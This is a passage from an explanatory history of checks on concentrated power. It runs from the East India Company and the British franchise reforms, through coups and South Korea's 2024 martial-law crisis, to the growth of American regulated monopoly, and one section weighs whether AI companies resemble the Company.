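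The act also declared conquest in India contrary to the nation's wishes and honour. But between 1798 and 1805 Richard Wellesley, the governor-general, conquered or took control of vast territories, and his superiors in London often learned of his plans only after he had acted on them.

### The trial of Warren Hastings

Hastings returned from India in 1785, and Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who had helped design Fox's bill, set out to punish him. The Commons impeached Hastings for bribery, extortion and other abuses, and his trial before the Lords opened on 13 February 1788. Burke complained that British India had "no people to control, to watch, to balance against the power of office" (quoted in Beck-Samuels, 2020, *How Should the State Interact Constitutionally with Corporations which have significant power*). Indians could not vote out the Company's officials or refuse to pay them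 taxes, so only Parliament could hold those officials to account.

The House of Lords heard the case against Warren Hastings in short sittings spread over seven years and acquitted him of every charge on 23 April 1795. One charge concerned 300,000 rupees from Nabakrishna, a Calcutta merchant who wanted an official post and got it. The prosecution called the money a bribe. During the trial, Nabakrishna said it had been a loan and sued to get it back. According to Robins, the courts decided nine years after the acquittal, when Nabakrishna was already dead, that the money had been a gift, so Hastings did not have to repay it.

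Hastings's trial may have made later governors more careful, since he spent about £70,000 on his defence. But it came too late to prevent anything he had done, and Wellesley began his conquests three years after it ended.

### How the Company lost its monopolies and then India

The Company survived the renewals of the 1780s and 1790s partly because the government needed its army and its votes in the Commons. The army was defending India against France, and Bogart argues that ministers could not risk a serious quarrel with the Company. In 1790, 35 of its 69 representatives in the Commons supported Pitt, who could have struggled to govern without them. *The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858* counts about 45 "nabobs", men who had returned rich from Company service, in the Commons between 1784 and 1790. They caused much resentment but never voted as a bloc.

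The fixed renewal dates helped the Company's opponents by telling them when to organise. Before the 1793 renewal, the minister Henry Dundas planned to publish details of the Company's trade and revenue so that members could judge for themselves, according to a report in houghton.hk's *Asia Economy 1793*. Twenty years later, merchants and manufacturers, led by those of Liverpool and Manchester, sent Parliament 130 petitions to open the trade.

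The government gave way in 1813 partly because northern industry had grown and more ministers believed in free trade. The Company had also lost allies in government by chance. In April 1812, 57 per cent of its members in the Commons supported the government. An assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May, and after an election that autumn only 28 per cent supported his successor. The Company kept its China monopoly until 1833 because of the tax revenue from tea. In 1810 taxes on the Company's tea, which came from China, supplied 4.5 per cent of government revenue, while taxes on all its other goods supplied 0.2 per cent.

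After 1833 the Company no longer traded. It governed India under the Board's supervision and paid its shareholders a fixed dividend out of Indian taxes. In 1853 Parliament took the civil appointments away from the directors and had them filled by competitive examination. This removed much of the danger that Fox's opponents had feared, because a minister who took over the Company could no longer give those jobs to his friends.

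In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the war that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people. Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown in 1858 and dissolved what remained of the Company in 1874. Under Crown rule, Indians still could not vote for the Parliament that governed them, and Dalrymple concedes that Britain went on exploiting their economy much as before. A famine between 1876 and 1878 killed more than five million people. India became independent only in 1947.

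### Do technology companies resemble it?

Dalrymple's essay, which first appeared in the New York Times in August 2026, argues that large technology companies are acquiring the powers of states as the Company did. He points to their lobbying and their growing role in war. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to provide his Starlink satellite service near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly thwarted a Ukrainian naval drone operation. The Pentagon has awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Dalrymple concludes that governments can still control such companies but lack the courage to do so.

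His comparisons of size are less convincing. He compares the market value of the chip maker Nvidia, over $5 trillion, with Germany's yearly output. But market value is what investors would pay for a company's future profits, and Nvidia cannot spend it as the East India Company spent Bengal's taxes.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, drew nearly the opposite lesson about ten weeks earlier in *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026), which argues against public ownership of AI companies. It traces many of the Company's vices to its position as an arm of the British state. If that is right, bringing AI companies closer to government would make them more dangerous.

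The order of events counts against this. Clive secured Bengal's taxes without instructions from the directors, as the Institute itself says, and well before Parliament took any part in governing India. Robins calls the conquest an extreme form of corporate takeover and says the Company became the state's agent only later. The state did help by granting the monopoly and, as Inkstick Media notes, by lending the Royal Navy. But the Institute's argument is better at explaining why Parliament was so slow to act, because the government took £400,000 a year from the Company and later relied on its army.

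The Company could pay its army from Indian revenue, six months' sail from London. AI companies have no soldiers and no territory to tax. The leading AI developers depend on customers and investors for money, and they are headquartered in the United States, where courts and police can reach them within a day. The US government could therefore act against one of them far faster than Parliament acted against the Company.

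It may not want to, though, if its armed forces come to rely on a developer's systems. Ministers in the 1780s had the legal power to press the Company harder but needed its help against France. So military dependence is a better reason than the companies' size to take Dalrymple's comparison seriously. A software supplier still has less power than the Company did, because the soldiers who use its software answer to the state. The supplier can refuse to serve them, as Musk did in Ukraine, but a government can retaliate, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

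A government that seized an AI developer would face the same objection as Fox's bill, because ministers would add the company's AI systems to the powers they already have. Charter renewal is a milder tool, but AI developers are ordinary corporations, which can exist indefinitely without renewing a charter. A legislature could create a similar opportunity by requiring a licence that expires after a fixed term. Twenty years would be far too long for companies that replace their models within months. A shorter term would help only if officials were prepared to refuse a renewal. Despite its threats, Parliament did not refuse one to the united company for more than a century.

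## Why rulers keep to the rules: votes, taxes, soldiers and courts, from 1832

The Parliament that took control of the East India Company answered to very few people. Around 1830, at most 3 per cent of England's population could vote. Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had about 232 inhabitants and elected two members, according to Aidt and Franck in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*. Manchester elected none. The members could have kept this system, but between 1832 and 1928 they and their successors gave the vote to nearly every adult.

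### Fear of revolution

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich gave the poor the vote to avoid a revolution. Giving them money would have cost the rich less, but the poor would not have trusted a promise of continued payments. The poor can usually threaten a government only for a short time, and once the threat has passed, the rich have no reason to keep paying. The vote is more convincing because it lets the poor set taxes themselves.

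A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows when money is enough to prevent a revolution. A poor household earns 10 a year. Taxing the rich as heavily as possible would raise that to 20. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth but leave the household with 16 a year for good. In judging an offer, the household gives this year a weight of 10 per cent and all later years together 90 per cent.

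Suppose the rich keep power and pay only when the poor can threaten them. The household gets 20 this year. If the threat returns in one year out of ten, the household will get an average of 11 in later years. The offer is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 11, or 11.9 a year. That is less than the 16 from a revolution, so the rich must offer the vote, which is worth 20. If the threat returned in eight years out of ten, later years would average 18 and the offer would be worth 18.2. The household would accept it, and the rich would stay in power.

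In this model, poor people who are well organised are less likely to win the vote, because they can make the rich keep paying even without it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain Germany. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had Europe's largest socialist party, and its government introduced a welfare state but did not let parliament choose the ministers until the defeat and unrest of 1918.

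In Britain, riots and mass protests came before the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first, told the Lords in November 1830 that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". Sweden's conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918, after workers' protests and revolutions abroad frightened them.

The model fits the reform of 1832 less well than Grey's words suggest. The Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class property holders, not to the farm labourers who had rioted. In the model, a partial extension achieves nothing unless it makes the poor a majority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow gradual reform. They also assume that nobody can take the vote away, but France gave it to all men after the revolution of 1848 and took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Their companion paper,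 *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), drops this assumption, so the rich may back a coup to escape the higher taxes they pay under democracy.

### Reform in the elite's own interest

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue instead that much of the elite stood to gain from a wider vote, even if nobody threatened them. When few people could vote, politicians won elections by handing out favours to voters who might switch sides. The rest of the elite got none, and little money was left for things that would have helped them all.

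Suppose that 100 people can vote in a town. Seventy always support the same party and 30 are undecided. The government has 60 to spend. It can pay each undecided voter 2, or build a sewer worth 1.5 to everyone in the town. The undecided voters prefer the cash, so politicians offer cash and the other 70 get nothing. Now 900 more people get the vote, and 270 of them are undecided. The government could now pay each of the 300 undecided voters only 0.2, so they prefer the sewer and politicians offer that instead. The 70 loyal voters, who were a majority of the old electorate, therefore gain from extending the vote.

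British cities badly needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and it could spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for drains, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief, which should have risen if the rich were buying off the poor, fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century.

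The evidence from public spending favours Lizzeri and Persico's theory for 1832 but is less clear for the later reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, but the First World War had pushed them up. Cities might also have built sewers without a wider vote, because they were growing so fast. Lizzeri and Persico describe their theory as a complement to the older one, and they do not deny that fear played a part.

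The House of Commons first approved the reform bill in March 1831, by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck compared the explanations using the record of that vote. They found that petitions and peaceful meetings in a member's constituency did more to win his vote than violent unrest in towns. Riots in the countryside had no clear effect. Some members also supported the bill out of self-interest, especially where the surrounding county stood to gain seats. Aidt and Franck estimate that the bill would have failed without these influences.

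Grey then called an election, in which rural riots did matter. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots by farm labourers and compared them with the results in England's 244 constituencies. Places near the riots turned towards candidates who favoured reform. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains in their most cautious estimate, and for all of them when other methods are used. The Lords still rejected the bill, but gave way in 1832, after unrest in the cities, when the king promised to appoint enough new lords to pass it.

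*Workers of the World, Unite!*, which covers Europe from 1820 to 1938, measures the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. It finds strong support for Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites extended the vote to avert revolution, so fear does seem to have pushed elites towards reform. In 1832, though, Parliament gave the vote to people it trusted more than the rioters, and peaceful campaigning helped to persuade members that reform had wide support.

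### Taxes, labour and soldiers

Ordinary people can also restrain a ruler by withholding something he needs. A ruler who depends on their taxes, work and military service has to bargain with them, as the Stuart kings had to with Parliament. *Workers of the World, Unite!* finds some evidence that war led governments to widen the vote. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the First World War.

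If this theory is right, a ruler who can do without taxpayers should be harder to restrain. Oil provides a test, because a government can earn a great deal from it with relatively few workers while hardly taxing anyone else. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil tended to be more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not.

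Ross tested three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of a say. These governments can also spend more on police and soldiers to suppress opposition. Oil wealth may also fail to bring the social changes, such as better education and more specialised work, that help people to organise. Ross found at least limited support for all three.

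But oil exporters differ from other countries in many ways, and some might have been authoritarian without oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raise this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they looked at whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals, and found no sign that it did.

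Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that oil began to block democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. This fits the theory, since oil can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only if he gets the money. But choosing a new starting date also makes an effect easier to find, so the reply does not settle the argument.

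Latin America is a further difficulty. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning's explanation is that rich people have less to fear from democracy if the government can fund itself from oil instead of their taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies the same, because in it the rich resist democracy to avoid being taxed.

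In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross defended the narrower claim that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that oil destroys democracies. Norway, for example, was democratic before it found oil and remains so. Even an authoritarian oil state needs many soldiers and police officers to obey it, though AI might one day reduce that need.

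### How legislatures and voters give up their checks

Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, gave up its powers on 23 March 1933. The Enabling Act allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament for four years, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed two-thirds of the votes, but Hitler's Nazi party and its Nationalist allies held only 340 of the 647 seats.

The government had already used an emergency decree to arrest Communist members or force them into hiding, and none of the 81 voted. The Nazis pushed through a rule that counted absent members as present, so that opponents could not block the Act by staying away. Armed stormtroopers stood in and around the hall. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, and only the Social Democrats voted against it.

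The 444 votes would have been more than two-thirds of a full house, so the missing members do not explain the result by themselves. Hitler got that many because the Catholic Centre Party and several smaller parties voted with him. The Centre's members feared violence and hoped Hitler would keep his promises about the Church. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party. The two-thirds rule was meant to protect the constitution, but it could only work if enough members were willing to vote no and safe enough to do it.

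Legislators may also give way without being threatened. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that members of Congress are often more loyal to their party than to Congress itself, contrary to what Madison expected. Members of the president's party share in his successes, so they have little reason to investigate him when they control Congress, while the other party has good reason to when it is in control. Congress has the same legal powers in both cases, so how strongly it checks the president depends on the last election. One remedy is to give the opposition powers of its own. In Germany today, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry.

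An elected leader whose party has a large majority can go further. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), observes that open coups and blatant election fraud have become less common. Leaders more often weaken, one by one, the institutions that could restrain them, usually through laws or referendums. This process, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandisement, is hard to resist because each change may look minor or have a plausible excuse.

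In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won 53 per cent of the vote in 2010 and 68 per cent of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Among many other changes, it lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The European Union's highest court ruled in November 2012 that this broke EU law. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and few of the judges got their old positions back.

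In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2013), Acemoglu, Robinson and Ragnar Torvik explain why voters sometimes support removing checks on a president. Checks stop a president from enriching himself, but a president who can take little from office is also cheaper to bribe. A small, rich and well-organised elite can pay him to keep its taxes low. Poorer voters may therefore prefer a president who takes more for himself but is too expensive for the elite to bribe.

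The three economists point to Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia, where voters approved constitutions that strengthened the president. In Ecuador, 64 per cent did so in 2008. These cases are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, since people may have voted for a leader they liked. The theory does explain why warnings about abuse of power may fail to persuade such voters, because they already expect some abuse and think the alternative is worse.

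V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to score each country's institutions, has the most detailed figures on how many countries are losing such checks. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The 44 countries were home to 41 per cent of the world's people. Only 18 countries were becoming more democratic in 2025.

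Censorship of the media was the most common tactic, used in 32 of the 44 countries. Legislatures' power to restrain the executive had weakened over ten years in 21 countries and grown in only four. In the United States, the score for this power fell by a third in 2025 alone, to its lowest level in more than a century, while the scores for elections stayed about the same. This resembles the pattern Bermeo described, in which voting continues but other limits on the leader weaken.

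A country counts as becoming more autocratic if small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The list therefore includes Italy and the United Kingdom, which V-Dem still classes as democracies. A few large countries also have a big effect on the share of the world's population. Our World in Data (2022, updated April 2026) compares several measures of democracy and concludes that the decline is substantial, but also uncertain and limited.

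### Why officers join a coup

A leader who openly breaks the rules may need soldiers to enforce his decision, and people who want to overthrow a government usually need them too. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana. He concluded that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

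Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at −10. If nothing else matters to her, she will join a coup when she thinks it is more likely than not to succeed. If she also believes coups are wrong, and her guilt at joining one would count as −4, she will join only when she thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. Her principles raise the odds she requires, but she may still join a coup she believes is wrong if she expects everyone else to join.

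Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They often seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already taken power, and if enough officers believe them, the coup succeeds. Singh found that coups led by top generals succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and those led from the lowest ranks less than a third. Generals can summon other commanders and present the coup as already decided.

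The same logic can help a government. When Spanish officers seized parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos called regional commanders and then opposed the coup on television, in uniform. Officers who were waiting to see which side would win now knew that their colleagues had heard the same message, and the plotters surrendered the next day.

### South Korea's night of martial law

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10.30 pm on 3 December 2024. His opponents controlled the National Assembly and had cut his budget and impeached several of his officials. Yoon met his ministers for only a few minutes before the declaration. Some objected, but they could not stop him. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control.

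Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members, at least 151, demands it. Police were closing the gates of the Assembly building, but television channels stayed on air and phones kept working, so members and thousands of other citizens knew what was happening and hurried there. Some members, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbed the fence.

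The soldiers could have arrived first. Helicopters carrying special forces had to cross restricted airspace over Seoul, and officers at the capital's defence command withheld permission because they did not know the flight's purpose. The helicopters landed shortly before midnight, about 40 minutes later than they might have. Soldiers broke in through windows, and the Assembly's staff held them back with furniture and fire extinguishers. At about 1 am, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party.

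Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he had received a similar order from his commander and had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove members, but the Constitutional Court believed the officers.

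Judging by Singh's figures, an attempt backed by the president, the defence minister and senior generals should have had a good chance. But Yoon had told few officers about his plan, and many learned of it from television. They had no reason to think that the rest of the army supported him, and the crowd and live broadcasts made success look less likely. They also knew that troops enforcing martial law had killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju in 1980, and that a court had convicted the generals responsible in 1996.

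The Assembly's vote gave hesitant officers a legal reason to withdraw, but it could not make Yoon comply. He waited more than three hours before lifting martial law, and prosecutors later alleged that he had told a commander he could declare it again. If more officers had obeyed him, the Assembly might never have voted, or he might have ignored the result.

Party loyalty then nearly kept Yoon in office. The Assembly needed 200 votes to impeach him. On 7 December almost all of his party's members walked out, and only 195 members voted. After a week of protests, the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. At least 12 members of his party must have voted to impeach him, and the motion would have failed if five of them had not.

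Impeachment suspended Yoon, but only the Constitutional Court could remove him. Removal required six votes and three of the court's nine seats were empty, so a single dissent would have returned him to office. The prime minister, as acting president, refused to fill the seats, so the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement appointed two judges. The eight judges removed Yoon unanimously on 4 April 2025, two weeks before two of their terms ended. They noted that the Assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

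Investigators also struggled to arrest Yoon. On 3 January 2025 the presidential guards blocked them for more than five hours, until the investigators left. When they returned on 15 January with many more police, most of the guards did not resist. Like the officers in December, the guards had to judge whether their colleagues would fight for Yoon, and this time few seem to have thought they would.

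In February 2026 a Seoul court found Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It also sentenced his former defence minister to 30 years. Yoon appealed. Nord and colleagues classed South Korea as a liberal democracy at the end of 2025. The trial could not have stopped the soldiers on the night, but officers who receive such an order in future will have to consider that they could go to prison for obeying it.

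## How regulated monopoly was built, 1877 to 1944

In the 1870s, a few Chicago firms decided what farmers in the American Midwest paid to store grain. The farmers could vote for their state legislators, and the Illinois legislature responded by setting a maximum price. Over the next seventy years, American governments developed this price limit into a system that left monopolies in private hands but controlled what they charged and whom they served.

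### Innkeepers, wharves and grain elevators

English judges had long imposed special duties on some trades. An innkeeper with a free room had to take in any traveller who could pay, unless he had a good reason to refuse. A common carrier, who moved goods for the public, had to accept what customers brought him. Lawyers often attribute these duties to monopoly, since a traveller who reached an inn at nightfall had nowhere else to go. But many towns had several inns, and legal historians have offered other explanations. One is that an innkeeper who invited the whole public in could not choose among those who came. If that is right, a business can owe service to everyone even when it has competitors.

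English judges treated monopoly as a reason to limit prices. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, wrote that if a port had only one wharf, the wharf was "affected with a public interest" and its owner could charge only reasonable rates. In 1810 an English court applied Hale's rule to the London Dock Company, which had the only warehouses where importers could store certain wines before paying duty on them.

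Chicago's grain elevators stood between the railroads and the river, and used steam power to lift grain from railroad cars into tall bins before it was loaded onto ships. According to *Supreme Court Case*, an annotated edition of the ruling that followed, nine firms jointly fixed the price of storage. Farmers across a vast area had to pay it to get their crops to market. Illinois capped the price in 1871, but Munn & Scott, one of the firms, kept charging more.

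The firm's owners argued that the state was taking their property without due process of law, which the Constitution forbids. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite noted that legislatures had set prices for ferries, bakers and innkeepers for centuries. Following Hale, he held that an owner who offers his property for public use must accept public control while he does so. Waite admitted that legislators could abuse this power, but thought voters, rather than judges, should correct them.

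Justice Stephen Field objected that the public has an interest in almost every business. If a legislature could set the price of storing grain, he wrote, it could also set the rent of every house. Waite had no good answer, because he did not specify how much public interest his test required. The Court spent nearly sixty years deciding which industries qualified, and in 1934 it stopped treating them as a separate class.

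### When one firm is cheaper than two

Meanwhile, economists found a better reason to treat some industries differently. *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (McNish, 2025) describes how American and British governments chartered rival railroads and encouraged them to compete. Either the railroads cut prices until some went bankrupt, or they merged or formed cartels. Customers ended up facing a monopoly anyway. By the 1870s Charles Francis Adams Jr., a journalist who became a railroad regulator, had concluded that competition in such industries always destroys itself. In 1889 the economist Richard Ely called these industries "natural monopolies".

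Economists now call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could, however they divide the output. If C(q) is the cost of supplying quantity q, then for two firms this means C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) for every way of dividing the total Q into q₁ and q₂.

Suppose a town has 100,000 households. A network of water pipes costs $10 million a year, however many households use it, and the water costs another $50 per household. One company can supply the town for $15 million, or $150 per household. Two companies, each with pipes under every street, would spend $25 million, or $250 per household.

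The two companies would also struggle to survive. Once the pipes are in the ground, each gains by winning a customer at any price above $50, so they undercut each other until neither can pay for its pipes. When one fails or they merge, the remaining company can charge as much as households are willing to pay.

Whether an industry passes the test depends on the size of the market as well as the technology. If a power station runs most cheaply at 100 megawatts, a town that needs 100 megawatts should have only one station. A region that needs 5,000 megawatts can have fifty competing stations, although a single set of wires may still be cheapest.

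McNish raises the problem that, by the 1920s, the early theory's reasoning about price wars seemed to apply to nearly all large industries, since most had expensive factories and low costs for each extra item. In the 1930s the economists Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson explained that many such firms could compete because their products differed. A carmaker, for example, could charge more than the cost of building one more car without losing every customer to a rival. This explanation does not apply to two water companies, because their water is the same.

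### Antitrust and the break-up of Standard Oil

Where a market has room for several efficient firms, a government can attack the monopoly itself. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited monopolising trade between the states or making agreements that restrained it. The act had little effect at first. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that controlled about 98 per cent of American sugar refining, because the Court considered manufacturing separate from trade.

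John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining by around 1880. It bought up rivals and negotiated secret discounts from railroads. For a time, some railroads also paid it part of what its rivals spent on shipping their oil. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to split into 34 companies. The Court also held that the Sherman Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade, so a company did not break the law merely by being large.

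The 34 companies created by the break-up did not immediately become independent rivals. They had the same owners, because each Standard Oil shareholder received shares in all of them, and many operated in different regions. Rockefeller was the largest shareholder. New oil fields and new competitors had already cut Standard's share of refining to roughly two-thirds by 1911, so it is hard to say how much of the later competition resulted from the Court's decision. The case against the company is also disputed. The economist John McGee argued in 1958 that the trial record contained little evidence that Standard had sold below cost to ruin its rivals, and that it had mostly bought them.

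McNish recounts that a central issue in the 1912 presidential election was whether to break up large companies or accept and control them. Theodore Roosevelt considered large combinations the result of an economic law and wanted the government to supervise them. Woodrow Wilson, who won, wanted to restore competition. In practice, the country used antitrust for most of the economy and regulation for industries such as railroads, telephones and electricity, where splitting a network could raise costs and the pieces might well merge again.

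### Why the railroad commission was weak until 1906

In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not set the rates for railroad journeys that crossed their borders. Congress filled the gap with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission and required railroads to publish their rates, keep them reasonable and charge similar customers the same.

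The act also barred railroads from charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one on the same line if conditions were similar. Farmers had especially resented such rates. A farmer near a country station with one railroad might pay more to send wheat to Chicago than a merchant farther from Chicago on the same line, in a city where several railroads competed.

The Commission could not enforce its own orders. If a railroad disobeyed, the Commission had to go to court, where judges could hear the evidence again, so railroads learned to save their best evidence for court. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not set a new one, so a railroad could lower the rate slightly and wait for another complaint. Another decision that year made the rule on short journeys almost useless. Railroads won 15 of the 16 Commission cases that the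 Supreme Court decided before 1906.

Some railroad men saw advantages in such a weak regulator. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Commission. He thought it satisfied the public's wish for supervision without supervising much, and he expected it to favor the railroads more over time.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 made the Commission much stronger by letting it set maximum rates, which took effect unless a court stopped them. Railroads also had to keep their accounts in a standard form and open them to the Commission's inspectors. From 1910 the Commission could suspend a proposed increase while it investigated, so customers no longer had to pay the higher rate during the dispute. In 1911 it refused the railroads a general increase. Some historians blame such refusals for leaving the railroads short of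 money for track and equipment before the First World War.

### Electricity, telephones and holding companies

Cities had usually dealt with gas, streetcar and electricity companies by granting them franchises to use the streets. Some councillors took bribes for franchises, and some cities granted several franchises for the same streets. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran an electricity company in Chicago, proposed that state commissions set prices and that each company have a monopoly in its area. He wanted to avoid both price wars and city ownership.

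Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions broad powers over utilities in 1907, and most other states had followed by the early 1920s. Because an industry leader had asked for it, critics suspected from the start that regulation served the industry. Sitaraman points out that utility law had several aims, including reliable service and faster building of networks, which could benefit both companies and customers. Customers could save money by no longer paying for two sets of wires, but only if the commission kept prices close to costs.

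Telephone companies posed another problem, because a telephone could only reach people on the same network. In 1907 independent companies had nearly half of America's telephones. Their customers usually could not call customers of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), so many businesses paid for two telephones. AT&T was buying independent companies and refusing to connect most of the others to its long-distance lines.

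The government threatened AT&T with an antitrust case. In December 1913 AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general with an offer that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its controlling stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company, and stop buying competing telephone companies unless regulators approved. It would also connect independent companies to its long-distance lines for a fee.

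AT&T gave up less than it seemed to. It did not have to connect local calls between its customers and a rival's in the same town, so a business there might still need two telephones. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them, and the Commission approved nearly all of them. By 1934 AT&T had about four-fifths of the country's telephones. The Communications Act of that year moved interstate telephone regulation to a new Federal Communications Commission, which could order companies to connect their networks, review their rates, and approve or reject new interstate lines.

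Electricity companies had found a way around their regulators. Many belonged to holding companies, which own shares in other companies. Suppose an electricity company has $100 million of capital, only $20 million of it from voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying slightly more than half of those shares, for about $10 million. If the holding company raises $8 million of that by borrowing and $2 million by selling its own voting shares, an investor needs little more than $1 million to control both companies. Adding another holding company, financed the same way, would reduce this to about $100,000.

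By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity business. They often charged their own electricity companies high fees for engineering or management, which those companies passed on to customers. State commissions could see these fees but often could not examine the books of the company charging them, because it was in another state. Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors.

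The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 allowed at most two layers of holding companies above an operating utility. It generally limited each group to a single connected system, and it barred groups from charging their own utilities more than cost for services. Another part of the same legislation gave the Federal Power Commission control over wholesale electricity sales between states.

### The tools and the abuses they answered

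By 1944 American regulators had six main tools, each of which answered a particular abuse.

| Abuse | Tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a customer away or abandoning a town | Duty to serve | From 1938, gas pipelines needed permission to end a service |
| Giving favoured customers a better price | Nondiscrimination rule | The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 |
| Cutting a rival off from the network | Interconnection | The Communications Act of 1934 |
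| Favouring the firm's own business over others that rely on its service | Structural separation | From 1908, railroads could not carry most goods they produced themselves |
| Building wasteful duplicates, or serving only the cheapest customers | Entry licences | From 1920, railroads needed approval for new lines |
| Charging monopoly prices | Rate control | The Illinois law that the Court upheld in *Munn* |

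Most of these tools are weak alone, so regulators usually combined several. A duty to serve does little if the company can set a price no one can pay, and a nondiscrimination rule doesn't help when every customer is overcharged. Price limits can also fail, because a company can respond by letting its service deteriorate.

Structural separation removes a conflict of interest that a nondiscrimination rule leaves in place. A railroad that owns a coal mine gains if rival mines wait longer for wagons, and an inspector may find it hard to prove that a delay was deliberate. Separation only works if the law defines ownership strictly. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, which gave railroads an easy way around the ban on carrying coal from their own mines.

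Entry licences are the hardest of the six to defend, since they protect the existing company. The argument for them is that a regulated company often charges everyone a similar price, even though some customers cost more to serve. A newcomer could take the city-centre customers, who are cheap to serve, and leave the existing company with the expensive ones in the countryside, whose prices would then have to rise. But a licensing body might also keep out a newcomer with a better product.

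### How a regulator sets a price

A regulator starts by working out how much money a company may collect from its customers in a year:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include wages and fuel. Depreciation spreads the cost of long-lasting equipment over the years it takes to wear out. The rate base is the value of the capital investors have put into the business, minus past depreciation. The allowed return on the rate base pays lenders their interest and shareholders their profit.

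Suppose an electricity company has operating costs of $60 million, depreciation of $10 million and taxes of $10 million. Its rate base is $200 million and the regulator allows a return of 8 per cent, or $16 million. The company may then collect $96 million. If it expects to sell 800 million units of electricity, it can charge 12 cents for each.

The company is not entitled to that $16 million. It earns less if it sells less than expected, and if it cuts its costs, it keeps the saving until the regulator next reviews its prices. But a larger rate base brings a larger profit, so the company has a reason to buy more equipment than it needs. Later economists studied this weakness closely.

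The formula does not determine the value of the rate base. If the regulator in this example valued the same equipment at $300 million, customers would pay $8 million more a year for the same electricity. For nearly half a century, companies and regulators fought over how to value the rate base.

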